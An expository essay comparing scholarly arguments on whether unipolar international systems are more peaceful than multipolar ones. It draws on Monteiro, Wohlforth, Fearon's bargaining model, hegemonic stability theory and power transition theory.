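# Whether unipolar international systems are more peaceful than multipolar ones

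## What a pole is and what counts as peace

A pole is a state in the top rank of power, and polarity is the number of poles in the international system. A unipolar system has one pole, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system three or more. Political scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about which of these systems has the least war. The argument changed when the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only pole, a position no state had held in modern history.

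No two great powers have fought each other since 1990. Yet the political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), counts the United States at war in 13 of the first 22 years of that period and concludes that unipolarity is not peaceful. William Wohlforth, in a 2012 reply, calls the same system the most peaceful ever. They largely agree about the events but disagree about which ones bear on the question, in large part because they define "great power" and "peace" differently.

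### Poles, hegemons and empires

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which shaped much of the later work on polarity, defines a pole by its capabilities. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth 2009) gives the conventional definition of a pole as a state that has an especially large share of the resources states can use to achieve their goals and that excels in every component of capability: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and the competence of its institutions. A system is unipolar when one state's overall share puts it unambiguously in a class by itself. The test is relative, so no fixed quantity of wealth or weapons makes a state a pole.

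Monteiro applies a more military test. He calls a pole a great power, and defines it as a state that can defend itself against any other and sustain military operations beyond its own region on a par with the strongest state. In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), he grants that the other nuclear-armed states might avoid defeat in a defensive war against the United States, but he counts only one pole because none of them can compete with the United States around the globe.

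Other scholars use a lower threshold. Jennifer Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, took a list of great powers since 1820 that historians and political scientists broadly accept and looked for the statistics that best reproduce it. The median great power on the list had a GDP only 27 percent as large as the leader's, and the middle half ranged from 17 to 45 percent. Nobody doubts that the Soviet Union was a pole, though it never got much above 40 percent. Lind puts China today at 130 percent. That figure must allow for lower Chinese prices, since the International Monetary Fund's 2023 figures at market exchange rates give about 72 percent, but China exceeds the threshold either way. Lind therefore counts two poles. Joshua Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, reaches a similar view of the threshold without a formula, noting that scholars still treat Austria-Hungary and imperial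 Japan as poles even though both were far weaker than the strongest states of their day. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth, in a 2023 reply to their critics, hold that the distribution of power resources remains closer to unipolarity than to anything else.

A low economic bar alone, however, would make Japan a great power in 2006, when hardly anyone doubted that the system was unipolar. Japan's economy was then about a third the size of the American one, according to Ikenberry and colleagues' figures, which is above Lind's median for a great power. Lind excludes Japan with a second, military threshold, as its defense budget that year was only about 8 percent of the American one. Lind's classification, like Monteiro's, therefore depends heavily on a military test. In a 2015 roundtable with Wohlforth and colleagues on Monteiro's book, Michael Beckley reasonably objects that Monteiro's test of global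 reach treats Chinese efforts to undercut the United States in Asia as merely regional, although a state that dominated Asia would find it much easier to project power elsewhere.

Scholars disagree less about the number of poles in earlier periods. Ikenberry and colleagues report wide agreement that there were four or more before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s, though Waltz was still describing the system as an altered form of bipolarity in 1993.

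A unipole, the single pole of a unipolar system, is easy to mistake for an emperor. Monteiro separates the two with three criteria:

- The system contains many legally independent states. An empire such as Rome or Persia denies its subjects that standing.
- The system is anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. The unipole is very strong, but other states keep real freedom to act against its wishes.
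- The system has only one great power. Once a second appears, the system is no longer unipolar.

The criterion of anarchy also distinguishes unipolarity from hegemony in the strict sense, in which one state controls the external behavior of all the others. Monteiro says his theory would no longer apply if a unipole grew strong enough to do that. Many writers use "hegemony" much more loosely, to mean leadership. Wohlforth, for example, uses "hegemonic rivalry" to mean a contest over who leads.

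Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish unipolarity from hegemony differently from Monteiro, who treats a hegemon as a state with more power than a unipole. They use "unipolar" to describe who has the material resources, and "hegemony" and "empire" to describe political relationships and degrees of influence. On their account, a state could hold most of the resources and still get rather little of what it wants. On either view, calling the world unipolar does not mean that other states obey the United States.

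Only the period since the end of the Cold War meets Monteiro's criteria for unipolarity. Napoleonic France does not qualify because, although it might have dominated the European continent, it was no match for the British navy. Nor does the United States of 1945 to 1949, which faced a Soviet army with unquestioned conventional superiority on the Eurasian landmass. Claims about how unipolar systems behave therefore rest on theory and a single example, and Monteiro considers that period too short to test his theory.

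### Ranks of states and kinds of war

Monteiro places two ranks of states below the great powers. Major powers can deter any attacker, by which he means they have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, but they cannot project power as the unipole can. His examples include every nuclear-armed state other than the United States (Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia). Minor powers are the remaining states, which cannot deter the unipole.

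Three ranks give six possible pairings, and so six kinds of war:

| | Against a great power | Against a major power | Against a minor power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great power** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Major power** | | 4 | 5 |
| **Minor power** | | | 6 |

The four wars Monteiro lists for the United States after the Cold War (Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq) are all of kind 3. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is of kind 5.

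Kind 1, war between great powers, is impossible in a unipolar system because there is only one great power. Under Monteiro's definitions, then, the absence of great-power war since 1990 is true by definition and is not evidence about the causes of peace. The claim that unipolarity favors peace among the great powers is informative only if "great power" is defined more broadly. Wohlforth, who makes this claim, counts states such as Russia and China as great powers alongside the United States. In Monteiro's terms, he is talking about kinds 2 and 4, which could have happened after 1990. Readers who miss this difference in definitions will think that one side has won the argument by definition.

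Monteiro's ranks group together very different states. Japan is a minor power, and so is Niue, a Pacific island state with an economy about a million times smaller. North Korea and China are both major powers. Monteiro recognizes that this looks odd, but he argues that we should judge definitions by their usefulness rather than as right or wrong, and that for his purposes the differences within each rank matter too little to justify a more complicated scheme.

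This defense works well if the question is whether a state can deter an American attack by itself. By that test, North Korea with nuclear weapons belongs in a different class from Iraq in 2003, regardless of the size of its economy. The defense is weaker for questions about the risk of war more generally, because Japan, a US ally, has the same rank as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which had no great-power protector. Monteiro has to add another label, the recalcitrant minor power, for a minor power that resists the unipole instead of accommodating it. Much of his argument depends on this label, which describes a state's policy rather than its strength.

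### Durability and peace

Peace differs from durability, which is how long a distribution of power lasts. In 1964, Waltz defined a system's stability as its durability plus the peacefulness of adjustment within it. By 1979 he had dropped peace from the definition, and in 1993 he said that conflating the two had been an error. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 1999) returned to the 1964 definition and argued that unipolarity is both durable and peaceful. Monteiro avoids the word "stability".

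He is right to distinguish how long a system lasts from how peaceful it is. By his dating, the multipolar system lasted from 1816 to 1945, far longer than the bipolar system that followed, and it included both world wars.

Monteiro treats conflict between the unipole and a rising challenger as a question of the system's durability, not its peacefulness, because the appearance of such a challenger would mean that the system was already becoming bipolar or multipolar. This excludes the worst war to which a unipolar system might lead from the assessment of how peaceful it is. Judging whether unipolarity is preferable therefore requires knowing both how much war occurs while it lasts and how likely it is to end in war.

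In this debate, "peaceful" means more peaceful than the alternatives, since nobody expects a world of independent states to have no war at all. Wohlforth lists several ways to measure it: the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that any given state is at war in a given year, and the size of armed forces relative to the economy or population. He thinks the best measure may be the chance that any individual will die in organized violence between groups. By all of these measures, he says, the period since 1990 is the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century.

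Monteiro instead measures the share of time that great powers spend at war and the rate at which they enter new wars. His unit is the great-power year, one great power existing for one year, which allows comparison between systems with different numbers of great powers. When there is only one great power, the score for the whole system is that country's record. Wohlforth complains that this is a convoluted way to say "Iraq and Afghanistan". The complaint seems fair if Monteiro's figures are used to judge how violent the world is. It has much less force if the question is what a state does with its power once it has no rival, since that one country's record is then the right evidence.

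### Why states fight at all

Whether one pole is safer than several depends on what causes war. Formal theorists of war start from a puzzle that James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so they would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement they would reach by fighting. The puzzle is why they sometimes fail to do so.

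Fearon illustrates the point with two players who must divide $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each side, and each then has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so any split between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting would. In the general version, the prize is worth 1, *p* is the probability that state A wins a war against state B, and *a* and *b* are their respective costs of war. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer any deal between those two limits to war, and such deals exist whenever war costs anything. Fearon assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide whatever is at stake.

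Given that such deals exist, an explanation of war has to say why states fail to reach one. Fearon finds two convincing reasons.

One is private information. If both players are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Rational leaders could hold these beliefs if each knew something about their own side's forces or resolve that the other did not. They could in principle clear this up by talking, but a state that wants a better bargain has reason to exaggerate its strength, or to hide its plans so that they will still work in a war, so the other side discounts what it hears.

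The other is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Suppose that one player's chance of winning will rise next year from 50 to 90 percent. It can promise an even split today, but next year war would be worth -$10 to its opponent (a 10 percent chance of $100, minus the $20 cost of fighting), so it could demand nearly everything. An opponent who expects this may prefer to fight now, while war is still worth $30, unless it can get enough up front to make up for the later loss. A war that a state starts to stop another from becoming stronger is called a preventive war. Within a country, a court could hold both parties to the original contract. Nobody can do this under anarchy, which is one reason to distinguish hegemony in the strict sense from unipolarity. A true hegemon could enforce bargains among all the other states, while a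 unipole can do so only partly. Nobody can hold the strongest state to its own promises in either system.

Fearon allows for a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided, but doubts that it explains much. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats it as a kind of commitment problem. Two states that both want an indivisible prize could draw lots for it at the same odds as a war and avoid the destruction of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

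Powell also thinks theorists have relied too heavily on private information. That explanation alone implies that states should become less likely to fight as they learn more about an enemy, but Britain became more willing to fight in the 1930s. Its leaders made concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted, then became readier for war as they grew more confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Powell traces preventive war and several other kinds of commitment problem to the same cause, large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. He also describes a separate mechanism in which a state may choose war because the cost of arming forever to deter a threat is higher than the expected cost of trying to remove it.

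None of this makes inequality of power a cause of war or peace. If one player in the $100 example has a 90 percent chance of winning from the start, war is worth $70 to the stronger player and minus $10 to the weaker one. Both still do better with any split that gives the stronger player more than $70 and leaves the weaker player something, though these terms are harsher than before. Anyone who claims that a single pole makes war rarer or more frequent therefore has to explain how it changes what states know about one another or which promises they can believe. Otherwise, they have to appeal to causes that Fearon deliberately sets aside, such as leaders who misjudge the harm a war will do or who leave others to suffer it.

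## The view that a dominant state prevents great-power war

Wohlforth's 1999 case for unipolarity contradicted the conventional wisdom that so much power in one state would frighten the others into building a counterweight. His core argument for peace, made in a single paragraph that Monteiro quotes, has four steps.

The American lead in raw power removes rivalry over leadership of the international system, an important source of conflict in earlier systems. No other major power can then pursue a policy that depends on defeating the United States in a war or a long contest, so none is likely to invite American hostility. The United States also has the means and the motive to maintain security institutions that ease local disputes and spare the other major powers an expensive arms competition. As long as balancing (building arms or alliances to offset the leader) costs too much, second-tier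 states do better by siding with the leader (bandwagoning).

Wohlforth's argument about challengers rules out only policies that require defeating the United States, whereas many wars just require that the United States stay out. Russia did not have to beat the United States to invade Ukraine in 2022. To explain peace more generally, Wohlforth also needs to claim that the leader will involve itself in other regions' disputes, which is a claim about how a state uses its power rather than how much it has.

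### Why the size of the lead matters

In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) name two main causes of past great-power conflict that they think American dominance has removed. One is rivalry over leadership, as when Germany challenged Britain before the First World War and the Soviet Union challenged the United States in the Cold War. The other is misperception. States that try to balance a rival have to guess at its strength and intentions, and their guesses contribute to arms races and to crises caused by miscalculation. If the leader is too strong to balance, other states have less reason to try.

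Fearon's $100 example, in which war costs each side $20, helps show why overconfidence is less likely to cause war when one side is much stronger. If two evenly matched sides each put their chances of winning at 75 percent, each values war at $55, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. If one side instead has a 95 percent chance and knows it, it values war at $75. Bargaining then fails only if the weaker side values war at more than $25, which means believing that its chance is better than 45 percent. In both cases the two sides' combined overconfidence has to exceed 40 percentage points. Near parity, moderate overconfidence on both sides is enough, but in a lopsided contest nearly all of the error has to come from the weaker side.

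When one state is clearly stronger, there is good reason to expect fewer wars that begin because both sides thought they would win. Its advantage does much less to prevent wars that begin because the sides disagree about resolve. The stronger side may know it would win but not know the least the weaker side will accept, since that also depends on how much the weaker side minds the losses of a war, and the weaker side has reason to bluff about this.

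The lead also has to be broad. Britain after the Napoleonic Wars was the leading commercial and naval power, but France and Russia both spent more on their militaries and had more men under arms. By the early 1870s the United States matched Britain's 24 percent share of the six leading powers' combined GDP. During the Cold War, the Soviet army offset the American lead in wealth. In each case, other states at least equaled the leader in some form of power. Brooks and Wohlforth saw no such gap in the American lead in 2002. The United States was about to spend more on defense than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, and its economy was twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest.

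How much of this still holds depends mostly on China. In 2002, Brooks and Wohlforth cited a forecast by China's intelligence agency that China would have between slightly more than a third and slightly more than half of American capabilities in 2020. China's economy, at least, has grown well past that range. Brooks and Wohlforth expected the United States to keep its technological, military and geographic advantages even if China caught up in total output. Shifrinson doubts that the technological gap would be decisive in a war between the two countries, because a state needs enough adequate equipment rather than the best equipment. China had almost no domestic computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the chips that the world economy uses.

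Shifrinson's doubt weakens the argument about miscalculation even if the system is still unipolar. Deterrence in a particular dispute depends on the balance of forces the two sides could bring to it, so the result of a war close to China could be hard to predict even if the United States were the only state able to fight anywhere in the world.

### Why other states have not combined against the leader

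European coalitions formed against the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, which seems to contradict the claim that balancing costs too much. Brooks and Wohlforth consider these cases poor guides because the would-be hegemons were centrally located, vulnerable to attack, and strongest in the ability to seize territory, the kind of power that most alarms neighbors. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak, friendly countries on the other two.

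If China, Russia, Japan or Germany armed itself to offset the United States, it would become an immediate threat to its neighbors, which would then balance against it. A coalition against the United States would also have to coordinate the forces of several governments, while the United States commands its own forces through one. Several of the obvious candidates for such a coalition are American allies and would have to give up the benefits of that alliance to join.

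Brooks and Wohlforth add that coalitions have sometimes stopped a state from becoming dominant, but have never toppled one that already was. This is limited evidence, because coalitions have had few chances to try, since Brooks and Wohlforth also say that no earlier system of sovereign states contained a state as dominant as the United States.

The behavior of the major powers in the first two decades after the Cold War fits the argument better. Brooks and Wohlforth report that most of them cut military spending as a share of GDP after 1995, and that the partnership between Russia and China involved no costly commitment against the United States. Russia mainly sold China Soviet-designed weapons. A decade later, in *Don't Come Home, America* (2012/13), Brooks, Ikenberry and Wohlforth cited several comprehensive studies that had found no balancing by major powers through arms or alliances,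 even though many scholars had considered George W. Bush's foreign policy unusually threatening.

Other states may have shown this restraint because balancing against the United States was hopeless or because they did not feel threatened enough to try. Stephen Walt, whose theory holds that states balance against threats rather than against power alone, concluded that the United States would provoke a hard coalition against it only if it had ambitions like those of Napoleon or Nazi Germany. If Walt is right, American conduct explains some of the restraint that Wohlforth's 1999 argument attributes to the difficulty of balancing.

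### Status and the clear hierarchy

States may also fight over rank, even when they have little material reason to. Wohlforth based a second argument on this in his 2009 paper *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*. He was responding to scholars who accepted that conflict among the major powers had been very low since 1991 but doubted that unipolarity was the cause. In mainstream theories of war, power matters in combination with dissatisfaction, and a sufficiently dissatisfied state may attack a far stronger one. On that view, explaining the peace requires explaining why the major powers have been fairly satisfied. Most scholars attribute this to nuclear weapons, the spread of democracy and the falling gains from conquest, none of which has much to do with the number of poles.

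Wohlforth argues that the distribution of power itself affects how satisfied states are. States value status for its own sake, and their status depends partly on their capabilities relative to others. When several major powers are nearly equal, their ranking is ambiguous, and each has grounds to claim a higher place than the others will grant it. This leads to more dissatisfaction and more clashes over the status quo. When one state is far ahead, the top rank is clear and competing for it makes little sense. Wohlforth compares this with how the distribution of income may affect competition for status within a country.

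This argument, unlike the one about costs, implies that a return to two or more poles would raise the risk of war even among great powers with little material cause to fight. It also gives a reason why unipolarity might matter among nuclear-armed states that are already fairly safe from invasion.

This logic also implies that the states just below a clear leader may still dispute their ranking with one another if they are close in power. States may also resent a ranking that is settled. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves wrote in 2002 that the world found the concentration of power in one state unfair, annoying and sometimes frightening. They thought this resentment produced more rhetoric than action, which suggests that the likely harm from challenging the leader deterred even dissatisfied states.

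### What the argument leaves out

Wohlforth limited his 1999 claim to peace among the major powers, and he thought the argument was weaker for regional and minor states. He also wrote that the main threat to the system was that the United States would fail to stay involved abroad.

In response to Monteiro's criticism, Wohlforth (2012) accepts that his earlier theory had no explicit argument linking peace among the major powers to relations between major and minor powers, or among minor powers. He still holds that unipolarity makes a contest for leadership very unlikely, but concedes that this does not fully explain why there has been so little conflict among the major powers. He argues that a full explanation must at least include the unipole's choice to provide security in the most important regions.

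In the 1999 version of the theory, the leader had both the means and the motive to engage, so engagement seemed to follow from the distribution of power. Conceding that engagement is a choice means that two equally unipolar systems could differ greatly in how peaceful they are. The absence of a challenger for leadership would still result from the structure of the system, but low conflict among the other major powers would also depend on policy.

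### The case for staying engaged

Brooks and colleagues defend a strategy of "deep engagement", in which the United States keeps its security commitments in Europe, East Asia and the Middle East, keeps substantial forces abroad and leads international institutions. Opponents of this strategy favor retrenchment, or restraint, which means cutting most or some of these commitments. Brooks and colleagues point out that even if the United States brought its forces home and slashed military spending, it would still have the greatest potential power of any state. The dispute is therefore about how a dominant state should behave, with its dominance taken as given.

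Supporters of this view claim that American alliances reduce the risk of war. A guarantee deters states that might try to dominate their region. It also reassures the ally, which then has less need for weapons that would alarm its neighbors. This eases the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The ally's dependence also gives the United States leverage to stop it from provoking a war and to discourage it from building nuclear weapons.

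South Korea is their clearest example of the last mechanism. As the Vietnam War ended and the Nixon administration reduced some commitments abroad, South Korea took the first steps toward a nuclear weapon, including a deal with France for a plant to extract plutonium. In April 1975 the United States pressed Seoul to cancel the program and ratify the Nonproliferation Treaty. Later that year the South Korean government indicated that it would have to resume the work if it lost American nuclear protection.

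Brooks and colleagues cite Taiwan as an example of the United States restraining an ally. The Bush administration worried that its deliberately vague commitment might draw the United States into a war, so it made clear that it opposed both an unprovoked Chinese attack and provocative Taiwanese moves toward independence. In 2002–03 and 2007–08 it actively opposed Taiwanese attempts to change the status quo, while also deepening defense ties with Taiwan and criticizing China's military buildup.

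The broadest statistical evidence that supporters of this view cite is a study by Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds covering nearly two centuries. It found that defensive alliances deter other states from starting disputes, and found no evidence that states with defensive allies start more disputes themselves. That result counts against the worry that guarantees make allies reckless. A study by Tongfi Kim found that states write most alliance agreements in ways that protect them from being dragged into a partner's war.

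Most of this evidence concerns alliances rather than unipolarity. The period Johnson and Leeds study was mostly multipolar, and the United States restrained South Korea's nuclear program during the Cold War, when Washington had a rival of equal rank. A unipole may be able to give such guarantees more easily because no comparable power backs the other side, but these cases do not show that it does. They support Wohlforth's claim about what engagement can do more than his claim about what unipolarity adds.

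Brooks and colleagues argue that American engagement helps preserve the lead in power that discourages challengers. Secure allies spend less on weapons, and the United States can press them not to sell military technology to potential rivals, as with the embargo on arms sales to China that began in 1989. In 2012, the more than sixty countries in the American alliance system accounted for about 80 percent of the world's military spending.

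### The reply from advocates of restraint

Many advocates of restraint doubt that American security guarantees are necessary. They draw on defensive realism, which holds that states mostly want security and can often get it without threatening others. They argue that Europe and Asia could stay peaceful without American protection because conquest is now very costly, defense is easier than attack, and states can credibly show that they mean no harm.

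Brooks and colleagues answer that states also want prestige and influence, so a state that is safe from invasion may still compete hard. They note that John Mearsheimer, who himself advocates retrenchment, gives perhaps the most frightening account of what would follow an American withdrawal, including arms races, nuclear proliferation and possibly great-power war. Regional specialists are divided. According to Brooks and colleagues, few expect intense great-power competition to return to Europe, but many are pessimistic about East Asia, where Japan and South Korea might acquire nuclear weapons and China might react. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be certain what would happen, because the United States has not withdrawn.

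Some advocates of restraint argue instead that peace in Europe and Asia is not worth the burden on the United States. This does not count against the claim that engagement makes the world more peaceful. Many of these advocates would also have the United States return if one state were about to dominate a region, and Mearsheimer thought it would have to play a key role in countering China. The two camps therefore differ less in practice on Asia than their slogans suggest.

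The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* offers a more direct challenge, mainly to Brooks and colleagues. It argues that alliances will probably fail to prevent conflict where it is most likely and are unnecessary in most other places. If so, guarantees prevent very few wars while exposing the United States to burdens it could avoid. The argument is hard to refute with examples, because a peaceful region full of American allies looks the same whether or not the alliances caused the peace. Johnson and Leeds's finding is some evidence against it, since alliances that were always either futile or redundant should have no deterrent effect on average, but an average over two centuries does not show which of today's guarantees are preventing a war.

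Advocates of restraint also argue that having forces that can intervene anywhere tempts leaders to use them. Brooks and colleagues accept that engagement makes American use of force more likely than full withdrawal would, because it creates more opportunities. But they reply that the argument rests mainly on the Iraq war, which accounted for 67 percent of American casualties and 64 percent of the budget costs in all the country's wars from 1990 to about 2010. They expected Iraq to discourage similar wars, as Vietnam had for the rest of the Cold War.

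Those percentages show that the costs to the United States were concentrated, but they exclude the costs to everyone else and cannot show that another such war is unlikely. Wohlforth likewise argues that unipolarity permitted the interventions but did not dictate them, so leaders could learn from them. A dominant state is also free to abandon its security guarantees.

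## The view that a leading state keeps order until it declines

Brooks and colleagues want the United States to keep leading because they think its leadership keeps the peace. According to an older group of theories, a leading state can do this, but it will eventually decline, and its decline may well end in a very large war. The best known of these is hegemonic stability theory, in which "hegemony" loosely means leadership. It began as an explanation of the Great Depression.

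### Why an open economy might need a leader

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973) that the slump was so deep and long because no state took responsibility for the world economy. Some state had to keep its market open to goods that producers were desperate to sell, lend abroad during downturns, and supply emergency credit in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but no longer could by 1929, and the United States was unwilling to.

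Eichengreen and DeLong's (2012) *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939* describes how the banking crisis of 1931 spread from Vienna to Berlin and then to London and New York. German banks held deposits in Vienna, London banks had lent to Germany, and investors who saw one large bank fail began to fear for the others. Stopping the crisis in Vienna would have helped every country it later reached, so each had some reason to hope another would pay to do so.

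Keeping the world economy stable is a free-rider problem. Suppose it costs 30 and brings benefits worth 100, which states enjoy in proportion to the size of their economies. If there are ten equal states, each gains 10, so none will pay 30 by itself. They would all be better off paying 3 each, but each would rather let the other nine pay. Now suppose one state has 40 percent of the world economy. It gains 40 from stability and will pay the whole 30 even if nobody else contributes. If its share falls to 25 percent, it gains only 25 and stops paying, even though stability is still worth 100 to the world.

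The arithmetic does not quite support Kindleberger's conclusion that the world economy needs exactly one stabilizer. Two states with 20 percent each could split the bill and gain 5 apiece if each could make its payment conditional on the other's. A single leader makes the problem easier, but negotiation can also solve it. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, found that negotiation and collaboration were central to the monetary system even when Britain or the United States dominated it.

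Eichengreen also doubts that a dominant state would make the others follow the rules. In his model, either of two countries can devalue its currency to take business from the other, but each devaluation damages a monetary system that benefits both in proportion to their size. Suppose a devaluation gains 3 units for the country that makes it and does 10 units of damage in total. Two equal countries would each bear 5 units of the damage, so neither devalues. A country with a fifth of world output would bear only 2, so it gains by devaluing. Its large partner could devalue in return to win back the 3 units, but would then bear another 8 units of damage, so it does better to tolerate the small country's devaluation. For the same reason, the large country has little reason to devalue first.

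Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, distinguish Kindleberger's version from one developed by Krasner and the political scientist Robert Gilpin. In the latter, states also worry about who gains more from trade, and a dominant state can safely open the world economy because the gains of others do not threaten its security. Kindleberger, Krasner and Gilpin all warned in the 1970s that the United States had lost its dominance and that the world economy would become less open and less stable. But in the late 1980s trade was still growing faster than output.

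A possible defense of the three writers is that American decline had stopped. The American share of the industrial democracies' output fell from 58 percent in 1953 to 40 percent in 1970, and was still 40 percent in 1986. But they had thought the United States was already too weak in the mid-1970s to sustain an open economy, so the fact that the economy stayed open while the share held at 40 percent is evidence against their view.

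### Gilpin's cycle of order and war

Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) extended the argument from trade to war. The strongest states shape the international order, including its borders, rules and ranking of prestige, to suit themselves. The order is stable as long as no powerful state expects to gain more than it would lose by changing it.

States grow at different rates, however, and the cost of maintaining the order tends to rise faster than the leader's ability to pay for it. Power spreads to other states while the borders, rules and ranking stay much as they were. Eventually a rising state can hope to gain by overturning them. Gilpin accepted that states might adjust peacefully, but he thought that throughout history adjustment had mainly come through hegemonic war, a war that decides which state or states will lead. The peace settlement creates an order that fits the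 new distribution of power, and the cycle starts again.

In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) traces this idea to Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. Sparta led the Greek world when power rested on farmland and infantry. Trade and navies then became more important, and Athens built walls that canceled much of the Spartan army's advantage. Sparta depended on slave labor and feared a revolt, so it could not or would not reform to compete. The Greek cities formed two blocs. Any gain for one bloc was a loss for the other, and a small incident could start a war.

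The Spartans eventually came to believe that time favored Athens, and they were deciding when to fight rather than whether to. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked, but the Spartans acted on their belief that it was still growing.

Gilpin's theory depends on something like this Spartan fear, because a mismatch between power and privilege does not by itself explain war. Sparta could have offered Athens a larger role, but, as in Fearon's commitment problem, Athens could not credibly promise not to demand more once it grew even stronger.

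Gilpin thinks most wars come from escalating disputes and have little to do with the structure of the system, so he does not claim that a leading state prevents ordinary wars. In his theory, a shift in power is necessary but not sufficient for a hegemonic war. The theory cannot forecast when such a war will come, who will start it or who will benefit, and Gilpin concedes that it makes no testable predictions. This is a serious weakness, since a supporter can always describe a long peace as the early part of the cycle.

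His three modern cases are the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second World War as its continuation. They fit the second half of the cycle much better than the first. The Thirty Years' War defeated a Habsburg attempt to dominate Europe rather than ending a settled Habsburg order. Before 1792, Britain and France had fought limited wars for nearly a century over which of them would be the leading power. The peace settlements did not usually leave one state dominant either. The peace of 1648 led to a balance of power, and the Second World War left two superpowers.

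These cases provide good evidence that very large wars remake the international order, but much less evidence about whether a single leader keeps the peace beforehand. The only system that is clearly unipolar by Monteiro's criteria began when the Soviet Union collapsed, without a hegemonic war.

### The challenger near parity

A. F. K. Organski had published a related theory, power transition theory, in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* (1980). It focuses on the two strongest states, the dominant nation and its challenger, and on the difference in their growth rates. A challenger that is far behind would lose a war, so it puts up with an order it dislikes. The danger of war is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger nears parity, though a satisfied one has little reason to fight even then.

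Fearon's $100 example shows why parity might matter. Suppose that the existing order gives $80 to the leader and $20 to the challenger, and that war would cost each side $20. The challenger gains by fighting only if its chance of winning exceeds 40 percent. At 50 percent, war is worth $30 to each side, so the challenger would no longer settle for $20. The leader, however, would do better to concede $35 than to fight. Parity therefore makes the old bargain untenable, but war occurs only if something prevents a new one, such as doubt about how strong the challenger has become or the leader's fear that one concession will lead to another.

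Organski restricted his theory to the period of industrialization, when some states grew much faster than others. He expected large, sudden shifts in power to become rarer once every state had industrialized, and thought a new theory would then be needed. Kim's *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (1992) extended the theory back to 1648 by counting a challenger's allies as part of its strength. This conflicts directly with balance-of-power theory, in which an alliance against the strongest state is a safeguard. In Kim's version, war is most likely when the two sides are roughly equal, and such an alliance may make them so.

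George Modelski's theory of long cycles holds that world leaders rise and fall over roughly a century. He argued that global wars since about 1500 had each produced a world leader: Portugal, then the Netherlands, then Britain twice, and then the United States. Each leader's advantage was greatest after the war and then eroded. *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (Thompson 1986) contrasts this model, in which unipolarity is the most stable phase, with Waltz's preference for bipolarity.

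Modelski and Thompson measured power mainly at sea. To count as a global power, a state needed at least 10 percent of ocean-going naval capability, which excluded eighteenth-century Austria and Prussia. A year that looks unipolar on this measure may have had several great powers on Monteiro's measure.

The theories also differ in which wars they cover. Organski and Kugler include the Seven Years' War of 1756–63, while Gilpin and Modelski do not. That war killed about 124,000 people a year in battle, compared with about 104,000 a year in the War of the Spanish Succession, according to figures Kim cites. Because there are so few very large wars, adding or removing one can change how well a theory appears to fit.

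### How to count the later war

Despite these differences, all of the theories expect relative peace among the strongest states while the leader is far ahead, and great danger when its lead disappears. Wohlforth's 1999 argument also expects peace while the leader is far ahead. He differs mostly in thinking that the American lead was so large, and American geography so favorable, that the danger was a long way off. If Gilpin is right that leadership weakens the leader, a large lead only delays the danger. Eichengreen reached a similar conclusion about the monetary system, finding that a leader's willingness to stabilize the system tends to undermine its ability to keep doing so.

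Some power transition theorists were more hopeful. The publisher of *Parity and War*, a collection with chapters by Organski, Kugler, Kim and others, advertised the conclusion that effective American guidance could secure peace for the next century. Under their theory, the United States would have to either stay well ahead or keep any state that caught up reasonably satisfied.

Anyone who uses these theories to show that dominance brings peace must also count the war at the end of that dominance. But unipolarity is not to blame for the whole of that war, because states grow at different rates in every kind of system, and multipolar systems have produced enormous wars too. If a multipolar system would have had an equally large war equally soon, the quiet decades under a leader are pure gain. Unipolarity is worse overall only if having a leader makes the eventual war more likely or more destructive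 by enough to outweigh those decades.

Gilpin gives some reason to think that a system with a leading state might have more destructive wars. He argues that states fight hegemonic wars with few limits because leadership of the whole system is at stake, and that the balance of power tended to keep European wars limited for about a century and a half after 1648. But that period had many wars and ended with the Napoleonic Wars, so it does little to recommend a system without a leader.

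### Was Britain ever a unipole?

Nineteenth-century Britain is the usual example of a leading state that kept the peace. According to Webb and Krasner, Gilpin described the system Britain led as unipolar and the one the United States led after 1945 as bipolar. But Britain does not meet the definition of a unipole used here, because France and Russia had larger armies.

Gilpin himself describes the settlement of 1815 as creating an equilibrium among the states of continental Europe, while British interests and naval power upheld free markets in the world economy. The long absence of a general European war could therefore owe as much to the balance among several powers as to British leadership at sea.

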